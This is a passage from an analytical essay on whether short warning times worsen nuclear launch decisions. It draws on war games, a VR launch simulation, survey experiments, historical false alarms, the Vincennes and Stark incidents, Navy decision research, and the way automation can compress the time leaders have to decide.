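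The social scientists thought this model of politics was absurd. In their own version, players relied on what they knew about each country's history, politics and culture, and no game went nuclear. W. P. Davison later wrote that participants felt "a sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticized.

The article attributes the difference to realism, which made players feel the weight of their decisions. That is plausible, but the mathematicians' rules may also have encouraged bombing. At one level of attack, a country destroyed 30 percent of its target's military if it struck before being hit, but only 15 percent if it had already been hit that year. If two powers each had 100 units of force, the one that struck first would have 85 left after retaliation and the other 70, so a player could learn to strike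 early from the arithmetic alone. The two games also had different players, and the mathematicians let everyone see one another's boards, so nobody can tell how much of the restraint came from realism.

Short deadlines do not explain the difference either. In the mathematicians' game, players chose war even though months or years of simulated time could pass before it started. Players in the social scientists' game made foreign policy moves rather than reacting to missiles already in flight.

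The political scientist Reid Pauly found similar reluctance among the officials and experts who played political-military games at MIT between 1958 and 1972. These games descended from the social scientists' version at RAND. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* reports his finding that the players rarely argued openly that nuclear weapons were immoral. They may have feared retaliation, or felt a revulsion they did not put into words.

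Proud Prophet may be consistent with this evidence. It was designed to test war plans, and players first used nuclear shells only when a defensive line was collapsing. Political games give players more opportunity to stop before the fighting starts. Leaders may be very reluctant to use nuclear weapons first in a political crisis but much less reluctant when they are losing a battle, however many minutes they have to decide.

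### The comparison nobody made

In one RAND game, the players themselves struggled with a short deadline. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three games about imaginary crises in Europe. In the first, 17 people took part over two afternoons, and teams of five had about an hour at a time to agree on plans, but they could not reconcile their views. Averch and Lavin blamed the short meetings, but also noted that nobody on a team had the authority to settle an argument. A president has that authority, so the same hour might have been enough with a real leader in the room.

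Military planners came close to comparing different warning times in the Ivory Item drills, which began in 1977. In the drill that President Carter joined, they simulated an attack by land-based missiles because it "would give time for dialogue", according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2024). Officials put the warning time at 17 minutes for land-based missiles and just over five for missiles from submarines. They also planned scenarios with submarine missiles, and others in which a crisis built up slowly and the president could consider options over a morning.

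In 1978, the Joint Staff wrote two scenarios that were identical except for how the Soviets disabled the ground links of the US warning satellites. It could have varied warning time in the same way, giving one group 17 minutes and another five, but no such comparison is known. Playing both versions with the same president would not have isolated the effect of warning time, because he would have had practice by the second one.

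In *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations* (2022), Anderson, a former Pentagon official, urged organizers to impose tight time limits on senior officials to increase the pressure, while accepting that no simulation can reproduce the pressure of a real crisis. Tight limits may be good training, but giving every group the same limit does not test how time pressure affects decisions.

The Cold War games show that leaders can reach a nuclear catastrophe even with days to think, but they cannot show that leaders decide worse in minutes than in hours. They also reveal practical problems that would waste scarce minutes in a real attack. When Carter joined his drill, more than 20 people were on the line. His deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, remembered Carter asking how he could take advice from people he did not know. Soon afterward, the White House ordered the Pentagon to keep unnecessary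 people off the next call.

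## A virtual-reality test with a 15-minute clock

In 1977, Carter rehearsed the decision whether to launch nuclear weapons, but Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a disarmament researcher at the University of Hamburg, found no evidence that any other president had taken part in a realistic drill (Borger, *'15 minutes to save the world'*, 2021). They built a virtual-reality simulation of the decision that anyone with a headset can try, and named it the Nuclear Biscuit after the card that carries the president's launch codes. Most participants in their studies launched nuclear weapons. The short deadline was only one of several possible reasons, so the result supports the claim that leaders decide badly in minutes less clearly than it seems to.

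### Fifteen minutes as president

In Borger's account, the simulation starts in the Oval Office, where a muted television shows a report on Russian troop movements. A siren sounds, and an officer takes the president down a hidden elevator to an underground situation room. A voice reports that sensors have detected the launch of 299 missiles from Russia. They are probably heading for the American missile silos, and the attack would kill about 2 million Americans. Meanwhile, a Secret Service officer talks about an evacuation by helicopter.

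*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons on US nuclear policy* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a digital clock that counts down from 15 minutes. When it showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds, a general from Strategic Command pointed it out to Borger and told him that the country would lose all its land-based missiles if he did not decide before it reached zero. Borger had slightly more time than Blair's schedule allows. Riles, who interviewed Weiner for the podcast episode *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, puts the time to decide at seven or eight minutes, which may be the time left after the briefing.

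A military aide then laid out three options on paper. The smallest was a strike on Russian missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases, which would kill 5 to 15 million people. A larger attack on Russian forces would kill 10 to 25 million. The third option added Russia's leaders and the industries that support its war effort, and would kill 30 to 45 million. None of the three sheets listed not launching as an option.

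The siren made it hard for Borger to follow the briefing, and he took a few minutes to remember that a president could have the siren turned off. He asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning, and his aides could not rule it out. His national security adviser, who had been stuck in traffic, recalled a recent report of an attempted attack on the warning network. Another aide asked Borger how he would face the country if he failed to respond.

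Borger rejected all three options. He ordered an attack on Russia's remaining weapons, to begin only after the first missiles had landed and proved that the warning was real. He wrote that he froze in the last few minutes and could not think of anything else to do. His decision process was still fairly good, since he questioned the warning and came up with an option nobody had offered him.

### Who took part and how many launched

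Weiner and Kütt collected their data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which hosted the project. In a summary for a later seminar there, they described the work as "an experiment and two controlled observations". In a controlled observation, everyone goes through the same situation. In the summary, they did not say what the experiment varied or mention a group with more time.

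According to the project's web page, results were expected in 2024, but no full paper on the virtual-reality studies seems to have appeared. Weiner and Kütt (2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*) deposited transcripts of the participants' actions and interviews in a public archive, with a release date of December 1, 2025. Those transcripts could settle several questions that the public accounts leave open.

Accounts differ on how many people launched. Press reports have put the share at 90 percent of 79 participants, or about 71 people. Riles gives two-thirds, which would be about 53 of the 79. The two figures may cover different groups of participants or be based on different definitions of a launch. Borger, for example, ordered a nuclear attack only after the incoming missiles had landed, so one researcher might count him as launching and another as holding back. A study of launch under attack should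 count only those who fired before the clock ran out.

Both figures are majorities, which fits what Kütt told Borger at the time, that most people chose to escalate and "only very few decided not to respond". Weiner added that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway, and that some seemed to pick an option because they wanted the experience to end. In a summary of their conversation, Riles wrote that people fell back on familiar language and habits, and protected military assets more than human lives.

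These reports fit all three pressures that a short window creates. The participants who wished they knew more lacked information, those who wanted it to be over may have had trouble thinking, and those who protected the missiles were responding to the penalty for waiting. Having an hour instead of 15 minutes would have made it easier to think, but it would have done little about the other two pressures if the sensors still provided no new information and the silos were still going to be destroyed when time ran out.

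### Whether the clock caused the launches

The launch rate cannot show whether the clock made a difference, because there was no comparison group with more time to decide. The Cold War games also lacked such a group, although this simulation at least puts many people through the same few minutes.

The deadline also came with a siren, overlapping voices, an absent adviser, a disapproving general and an aide's leading question, any of which might push someone toward launching. Weiner and Kütt could isolate the effect of time by giving a second group an hour and changing nothing else. Missiles from Russia would arrive in less than an hour, so this version would be less realistic, but it would show whether people use extra time to change their minds.

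The disarmament group Global Zero helped design and pay for the simulation. In Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, the group's director called for an end to launching on warning and for phasing out land-based missiles. Weiner said there that she hoped both to raise awareness of the dangers of US policy and to learn how people behave in a crisis. The first aim may explain why the simulation contains so many kinds of pressure, since a demonstration is most effective when the pressure is overwhelming. Researchers learn more from an experiment when they add one pressure at a time. The sponsorship does not make the results wrong, but it does mean that people who wanted to show that the president's job is impossible chose the siren, the script and the options.

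### Leaving "no launch" off the list

The options offered may explain the launches better than the time limit does, because even the least destructive option on the three sheets was a nuclear attack.

Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a separate survey experiment in which Weiner tested this idea. Some people could choose only among nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others also saw an explicit option not to launch. More people declined to launch when they saw that option, and the additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. Weiner concluded that these people had wanted to refuse but "didn't have the presence of mind" to ask for an option that wasn't listed.

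The size of the effect is unclear. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente write that "many" people choose not to launch when they see the option and that "most" retaliate when they do not see it. They give no percentages, and in early 2026 they still listed the paper on the experiment as a manuscript.

Weiner's explanation, that people failed to think of refusing, is also not the only possible one. Some people may have thought of refusing but assumed that the rules did not allow it. Others may have taken the new option as a sign that the president's advisers considered restraint respectable. In each case, the remedy would be to put "do not launch" on the page. But only Weiner's explanation has much to do with time pressure, because someone who believes that refusal is against the rules will still believe it an hour later.

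### Adding a milder strike

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found that the options people see affect their choices even when no missiles are on the way. The researchers surveyed 2,957 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States would probably win. The president could continue the war or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end it sooner. The researchers randomly varied how many American troops would die if the war continued, from 100 to 40,000, and in one version left the number out. About half the participants read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and the rest read that it would kill 2 million.

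After everyone had chosen, the researchers said that the military had revised its plan and now offered both strikes. Participants then chose again among the ground war, the strike that would kill 100,000 and the strike that would kill 2 million.

| Strike offered at first | Chose it at first | Chose either strike when both were available | Chose 100,000 deaths | Chose 2 million deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
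| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% | 28.2% | 4.0% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% | 34.9% | 5.1% |

Before the study was published, Scientific American attributed its results to the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes an existing one look better. A cinema might sell a medium popcorn for $7.50 mainly to make the large one at $8 look like a bargain. The published figures provide little evidence for this explanation. Adding the deadlier bomb hardly changed total support for a strike, because about as many people switched away from bombing as switched to it. Adding the milder bomb raised support by more than 12 percentage points.

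Most of that rise came from 169 people, nearly a fifth of those who had first preferred the ground war to killing 2 million civilians. One of them wrote that killing 100,000 was "kind of like a bargain". But across both groups, 59 people who had supported a strike switched to the ground war once they saw the two bombs side by side.

Being asked twice, which sometimes changes people's answers, cannot explain much here, because the group that first saw the milder bomb also answered twice and its total barely moved. In the last step, both groups had the same three options, but 32 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other chose a nuclear strike, so what they had seen earlier affected how they judged those options.

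If presidents respond the same way, adding smaller strikes to their options could make nuclear use more likely. Defenders of smaller options could answer that they also make it less destructive. In the group that first saw the deadlier bomb, support for killing 2 million people fell from 27.6 to 5.1 percent once a milder strike was available. Whether less destruction is worth a higher chance of nuclear use depends on how likely a small strike is to grow into a large war, as one did in Proud Prophet.

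The survey differs from the Nuclear Biscuit in that its participants were considering a first strike on a city during a conventional war, could always choose to continue that war, and had no countdown. Around 30 percent of them still chose a nuclear strike at first, so people do not need a deadline to make such a choice. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* recommends mandatory time for deliberation, but because the researchers did not vary the time available, their data cannot show how much it would help.

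Other factors mattered at least as much as the list. Support for the strike that would kill 100,000 rose from 13.8 percent when the scenario gave no figure for American deaths to 50 percent when it gave a figure of 40,000. People who held many punitive views, such as support for the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as people who held few or none. Such views differ from person to person, as do the self-esteem and decision style that Hermann and colleagues studied, so a survey average is a poor guide to what one president would do.

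### How the clock and the list work together

A short deadline may do some of its harm by limiting the options the president is given. The president's book of strikes is short because there would be little time to read it. Borger noted that nobody could present every reasonable alternative in 15 minutes, so whoever shortens the list has great power over the outcome. A president with an hour could ask for a fourth option, and someone might have time to prepare it.

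Researchers could separate the effects of time pressure and the option list by testing four groups, each with a short or long clock and a list with or without "no launch". If omitting "no launch" changes decisions only under the short clock, hurried people are probably forgetting that they can refuse. If it changes decisions equally under both clocks, the problem is how advisers present the choice, and more time would not solve it.

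The answer would affect which reforms are worthwhile. Adding an option to a page takes no time away from the president. Weiner wants "no launch" to get the same visual and spoken presentation as the strikes. Consulting more people does take time, so Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command who worked on the Iran survey, recommends it for a president considering using nuclear weapons first. In *Risky Business*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, he argues that the president should then have to consult the cabinet and military advisers. He sees little benefit in leaving the decision to one person when minutes do not matter.

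### Whether launching was a mistake

The simulation ends without showing what happens next, so nobody can judge the participants' decisions by their results. Calling a launch a bad decision therefore requires an argument about what a good president would do.

Someone who believes in deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, could defend the people who launched. The threat works only if the adversary believes it, and Defense Priorities, an American foreign-policy think tank, points out that an adversary may think it is a bluff. If Russia expected American presidents to hesitate, it might be more willing to attack. On this view, the participants who launched were carrying out the policy that prevents an attack. The theory does not require deterrence to be perfect. In *Fundamental Deterrence Challenges and Tailoring*, Payne (2026) accepts that deterrence will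 never be fully predictable, but does not consider global disarmament a serious alternative.

A critic would reply that the threat has already failed once the missiles are in the air. Launching in response cannot stop them. It can keep the silo missiles from being destroyed, but submarines could retaliate later, when the president would know whether the attack was real. If the warning is correct, many of the Russian silos on the target list may already be empty, and if it is false, the president has started a nuclear war. If the chance of a false alarm were 10 percent, the smallest strike in the simulation would kill an expected 500,000 to 1.5 million people because of an attack that never happened, not counting deaths from Russia's response.

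The critic has the stronger case about speed. Retaliation has to be likely for the threat to be credible, but it doesn't have to be quick as long as enough weapons and the means to command them survive. Defense Priorities, drawing on Thomas Schelling, notes that a threat needs an implicit assurance that the adversary will be safe if it complies. A president who launches on a false alarm attacks a country that did comply, so a reputation for launching quickly could weaken deterrence as well as strengthen it. The case for launching quickly is stronger if submarines and communications might not survive, but the general in the simulation warned Borger only about the land-based missiles.

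Weiner argued more broadly from her research, in a lecture summarized by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2025), that emotion and intuition dominate these decisions and that leaders may form their preferences on the spot. The survey results support the second point, at least for ordinary Americans. In *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* (2023), Weiner described a long-standing conflict in how Americans saw nuclear weapons. They embraced nuclear threats during the Cold War but found the weapons distasteful or even repugnant. People who feel both ways may have no settled preference, in which case their choices would depend heavily on how the options are presented.

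A high launch rate is weaker evidence that emotion took over, because a calm participant who believed in prompt retaliation would also have launched. Researchers could get better evidence from the transcripts by counting how many participants asked whether the warning might be false and how many asked for another option, and by recording how much time was left when they chose. If most people launched with several minutes left, they did not simply run out of time. The deadline might still have hurried them, since Shapiro and Gilbert found that people under time pressure decide earlier than they need to. In that case, they might not use the extra minutes a longer clock would give them.

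## Real decisions made in minutes

Participants in the Nuclear Biscuit never found out whether the 299 missiles were real. After several actual alarms and shootings, investigators established what the screens had shown, what the people in charge had believed and whether those beliefs were right. Nobody assigned the deadlines at random, so these cases can't isolate the effect of having little time, but they show how people used the minutes they had.

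### Four false alarms

| Date | What the screens showed | Who judged it false | How long it took | Evidence against an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 9, 1979 | A mass attack, including over 200 submarine missiles | US duty officers and commanders | Under 6 minutes | Satellites and radars detected nothing |
| June 3, 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | US duty officers and commanders | Within minutes, but the alert lasted 33 | Sensors detected nothing, and command posts saw different numbers |
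| September 26, 1983 | 5 missiles | Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer | About 5 minutes | Too few missiles for a first strike |
| January 25, 1995 | One rocket resembling a submarine missile | Senior Russian officers | About 8 minutes | Its path led away from Russia |

The missile attack conference that Carter rehearsed in 1977 was the last of three kinds of call in the American system. Duty officers at four command posts held the first. The second, a threat assessment conference, brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,703 routine calls of the first kind between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and no alarm had ever led to a missile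 attack conference.

The 1979 alarm began when a simulated attack got into the live computers of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. Operators saw what looked like an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and missile silos (Wright 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). In a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that officers recognized the mistake because they noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD reached its verdict in eight minutes, slightly longer than Brown reported.

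Accounts also differ on how strongly the forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level, although fighters took off and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

### An alarm longer than a missile's flight

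In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip at NORAD began replacing zeros with twos in messages to the other command posts. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), an article on the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig's website, reconstructs what followed. At about 2:25 a.m. in Washington, the screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, the duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. A minute later, NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything.

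The Pentagon's duty officer called the first conference at minute 14, after false numbers had appeared on his own screen. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a display then falsely showed that 220 missiles had already landed. The duty officer called a threat assessment conference at minute 24, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The conference ended at minute 32, so the officers had taken longer to resolve the alarm than a missile from Russia would have taken to arrive.

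Hart and Goldwater thought the people in the system had performed well. Every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, and the duty officer called the second conference to make sure everyone knew it. The article on Podvig's site calls this explanation too generous and questions why a group that already knew the answer had to go to a higher level to end the alarm. That is a fair criticism of the procedure, but the officers reached their judgment quickly, and most of the half hour went into getting the organization to act on it.

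When the fault recurred three days later, bomber crews started their engines again, even though NORAD had been trying to reproduce the error. NORAD rejected the warning in under four minutes, but Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for 17 minutes. Hart and Goldwater defended starting the engines as prudent, because bombers have only minutes to escape and crews can shut the engines down. This reversible step protects the bombers without forcing anyone to decide whether the attack is real. Silo missiles have no equivalent step, because they can't be recalled after launch.

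The computer faults of 1979 and 1980 were also fairly easy to catch. They corrupted NORAD's messages, but data from the satellites and some radars reached the command posts by a separate route. The officers could immediately check one against the other, so having only minutes did them little harm.

An alarm is harder to judge when a sensor is wrong. On October 3, 1979, a radar in Oregon registered a rocket body falling out of orbit as a missile launched from a submarine. William Odom, the military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the call about the alarm at four in the morning. He later told Brzezinski that it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

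### The call that nearly reached Carter

Brzezinski once nearly phoned President Carter about a false alarm. Robert Gates retold Brzezinski's story in his memoirs, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes. Odom woke Brzezinski to report that 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, but he waited for confirmation before calling. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to phone Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

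Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) says Brzezinski got the call on June 3, 1980. The hour of the call and the number of missiles reported fit June better. If Kimball is right, Brzezinski was told of thousands of missiles on a night when NORAD had ruled out an attack three minutes into the alarm.

Brzezinski used the time to get better information, as a careful decision-maker should. But he was also convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he told Odom to make sure the bombers were taking off. If the correction had come a few minutes later, an adviser who favored retaliation would have told Carter of an all-out attack.

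### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

In 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite warning center near Moscow, reported a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not trust the new satellite system. David Hoffman, who interviewed him for the Washington Post in 1999, wrote that he took five minutes to decide. At that point, any missiles would still have been too far away for Soviet radars to detect, so the lack of a radar signal could not show that the alarm was false.

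Petrov judged correctly from little evidence, and much of the story comes from his own memory. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors could have overruled him or waited for radar data, so his report may have mattered less than its fame suggests.

The 1995 alarm is the only one of the four known to have reached a head of state. Norway had notified Russia weeks before launching a large research rocket to study the northern lights, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. In a 1997 article in Scientific American, Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel wrote that senior officers took about eight minutes to determine that the rocket was heading out to sea, a few minutes before the deadline for a response. Some specialists on the Russian system doubt that Yeltsin was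 ever close to a launch decision. While he waited, the radars kept tracking the rocket, and its path became clearer each minute.

These outcomes are consistent with the high launch rate in the Nuclear Biscuit. The virtual president's aides can't offer any sensor reading that contradicts the warning, while the officers in the real alarms usually had such a reading or saw an implausible number of missiles. The real cases suggest that people hold back under a short deadline when they have a specific reason to doubt the warning. They are weak evidence of what a president would do if the satellites and radars agreed.

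### How much four safe endings can prove

Four safe endings are too few to show that the system was safe. If each of the four alarms that led to American threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 had carried a one-in-three chance of disaster, all four would still have ended safely about 20 percent of the time. Counting the 147 smaller alarms gives a better bound, but even with a 1 percent chance of disaster each time, the odds of getting through all 147 would be about 23 percent. The true risk was probably far lower, because most of these alarms were trivial and many more steps stood between a duty officer and a launch, but that judgment depends on knowing how the system worked, not just on counting safe endings.

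The record is also biased toward safe endings. If a false alarm had caused a nuclear war, the documents and the people who would study them might not have survived. Historians can therefore study only false alarms that ended safely, whether that outcome was nearly certain or lucky.

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued, according to a National Security Archive summary, that officers might have been jumpier if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Petrov's case is some evidence against this, since it came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Brown had the opposite worry, that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a real one. No nuclear case can test that worry, because no real attack has followed a warning. Naval and air-defense crews have faced real attacks as well as false alarms, and they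 have both acted on false alarms and ignored real warnings.

### The Stark had an hour

On May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had known about the jet since 8 p.m., when an American radar plane reported it, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. The missiles hit shortly after nine.

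The pilot fired one missile from 22.5 nautical miles away and a second from 15.5, according to RallyPoint's *Remembering EW3 Joseph P Watson USN KIA USS Stark*. These missiles cover about ten nautical miles a minute, so the crew had roughly two minutes to react after the first launch and a minute and a half after the second. The crew detected neither missile until a lookout saw one coming. The captain was not in the combat information center, the room from which officers fight the ship, and the automatic gun meant to shoot down incoming missiles was on standby.

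Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's inquiry, found that the Stark's weapons could have defended it if the crew had used them properly, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Iraqi jets often flew over the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran, and the crew did not expect one to attack an American ship. They had plenty of time to prepare but did not use it because they did not expect an attack. More time would not have helped unless something had happened in that time to change their minds.

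### The Vincennes had seven minutes

After the attack on the Stark, the Navy revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait to be shot at. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai with 290 people on board. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) combined witnesses' accounts with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which had recorded what its radar detected and which buttons the crew pressed.

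| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | 47 | The ship's radar detects the plane after takeoff from an airport that the Iranian military also uses |
| 06:50 | 34 | An operator picks up a brief military identification signal, and the crew hear that the plane is an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that the plane may be an airliner |
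| 06:52 | 20 | Captain Will Rogers holds fire; the plane is climbing and doesn't answer radio warnings |
| 06:53 | 16 to 12 | Crew members report that the plane is descending, but it is still climbing |
| 06:54 | 10 | Rogers turns the firing key; the missiles hit the plane 8 miles from the ship |

Rogers learned of the threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He spent only part of that time on it, because the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at high speed was throwing equipment around the room. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, estimated that Rogers actually had less than a minute to decide.

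The correct altitude was available throughout. The tapes showed a steady climb and a civilian identification code, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. The large screens in front of Rogers could not display altitude, so he relied on what people told him. The officer advising him on air threats could have checked the altitude on his own console but trusted the petty officer who was calling out a descent. The military signal had probably come from another aircraft on the ground in Iran.

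Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer, convinced that the plane was an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Their explanation matches Shapiro and Gilbert's finding that people under stress screen out information that conflicts with their expectations. Expectation again contributed as much to the error as time pressure did, although a calmer crew with more time might have looked at the console.

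Extra time improves a decision only if the information that arrives during it is good. Rogers had told his headquarters that he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited another minute and a half, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The altitude reports he received were correct until the plane was about 15 miles away. The false reports of a descent came during the time he gained by waiting.

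The closest comparison is the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, whose captain watched the same plane during the same minutes and judged that it was no threat. He considered its course, its lack of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and earlier flights. Two of his crew thought it was carrying pilgrims to Mecca. So the short time did not make the mistake inevitable. But the Sides was not in a gunfight and the plane was not flying toward it, so its captain had more attention to spare and less to lose by waiting.

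The official reviewers disagreed about what had led Rogers to fire. Crist thought that the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that this report alone had decided the matter, and listed the "extremely short decision window" among the problems that Rogers could not control. Both men supported the decision to fire, and emphasizing the lack of time made it easier to defend. Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters, which the published inquiry had not disclosed. The tapes are better evidence than the reviewers' opinions, and they show that the crew had too little attention to spare as well as too little time.

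### Patriot crews in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, twice shot down allied planes. On March 23, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The plane's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given its crew a fuller picture of the air traffic.

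The board also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. Of the four cases, this is the clearest one in which waiting would have prevented the error. However, the crew had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, so they might not have used a second minute even if they had been given it. Accepting the system's classification without enough checking is an example of automation bias.

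On April 2, another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance and noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots had engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a tiny misclassification rate will produce some false targets. A crew that knew these numbers would have had reason to demand more evidence, as Petrov did when he saw only five missiles.

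### The Navy tries to improve decisions

Fogarty had recommended that the Navy study how stress affects crews on modern warships. In 1990, the Navy began a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Researchers put naval officers in simulated combat information centers and gave them ambiguous aircraft and boats to identify in crowded waters. They changed the displays or the training without changing the pace of events, to see whether the officers made better decisions in the same number of minutes.

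In *Impact of Naturalistic Decision Support on Tactical Situation Awareness* (1996), Morrison, Kelly and Hutchins tested a new display that gathered the evidence about each contact in one place, including the evidence for and against its being a threat. Eight experienced command teams worked through scenarios using their usual equipment, with or without the new display. With the display, they identified more of the critical contacts early, spent less time asking one another to clarify the situation, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

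The display addressed the failure on the Vincennes fairly directly, since the officers there had the right data on a console that nobody checked. But eight teams are a small sample, and taking more defensive actions is an improvement only if the threats are real. A display that made officers quicker to defend their ship might have saved the Stark, but the officers on the Vincennes needed one that also made them slower to fire on an airliner.

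Training also helped. In *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Entin and Serfaty taught teams to notice signs of stress and to pass on information before anyone asked for it, which saves time when everyone is busy. The trained teams improved on their earlier scores and did better than a control group. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison alone, because the control group also had a chance to get used to the simulator.

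In another study in the program, *Vigilant and Hypervigilant Decision Making*, Johnston, Driskell and Salas (1997) trained some people to review all the information systematically before deciding, and others to scan quickly and consider only what they needed. On a simulated radar task, the quick scanners did better, with or without added stress. Researchers who score a decision process only on its thoroughness could therefore mark down the people who decide best. The result probably depends on the task, though, since someone identifying radar contacts makes many similar choices and can learn which cues matter.

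None of these studies changed the deadline, but they show that decision quality can vary considerably within a fixed time limit. This suggests that trained crews, at least, can sometimes make good decisions in a short time.

How far this carries over to presidents is uncertain. A captain may have to weigh one aircraft against the lives of a crew, and he can wait until the last moment to fire because his missiles reach their target in seconds. A president would be weighing millions of lives and would have to decide several minutes earlier to leave time for sending and executing the order. The TADMUS teams also improved through practice and feedback. A ship's crew can practice on dozens of ambiguous contacts in a few days of simulator training, but presidents hardly ever get this kind of practice.

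## How automation could shorten or lengthen the decision window

The Navy's TADMUS researchers kept the pace of events fixed, but automation can also change that pace. A leader has less time to decide if automation speeds up an opponent's attack, and more time if it speeds up the leader's own warning and communications. The best evidence with measured times comes from US Air Force experiments with staff planners, whose job differs a lot from a president's.

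### How faster machines take time away

Before striking, an attacker has to find targets, match weapons to them and send out orders, and the other side may notice some of this activity. Software that speeds up this work doesn't change the weapons' flight times, but it shortens the strategic warning a leader may get before any launch. Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, also save the time an operator would need to approve each shot.

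Better targeting can shorten the decision window even if weapons fly no faster. A country that hides its missiles on trucks or submarines can wait, because an attacker cannot destroy missiles it cannot find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 60 specialists, warns that AI might find these hidden weapons. If an attacker could locate a missile truck within ten minutes after it stopped, the truck's owner would have to use the missile, move it or risk losing it.

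When one side speeds up its launch procedure, the other has a reason to do the same. Suppose two rivals each need ten minutes to carry out a launch order, and each can see the other's preparations during that time. One of them automates the procedure and cuts it to five minutes. Its leader would then have five more minutes to decide when under attack, but the rival's leader would get five minutes' less notice of a first strike. If the rival automates too, both leaders would have the same time to decide as they did originally, but both launch procedures would have lost five minutes in which somebody might have caught a mistake.

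Machines on opposing sides may also react to one another faster than people can intervene. The usual analogy is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. In a report that autumn, US market regulators said high-speed trading firms had bought and sold more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds, largely passing them back and forth. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

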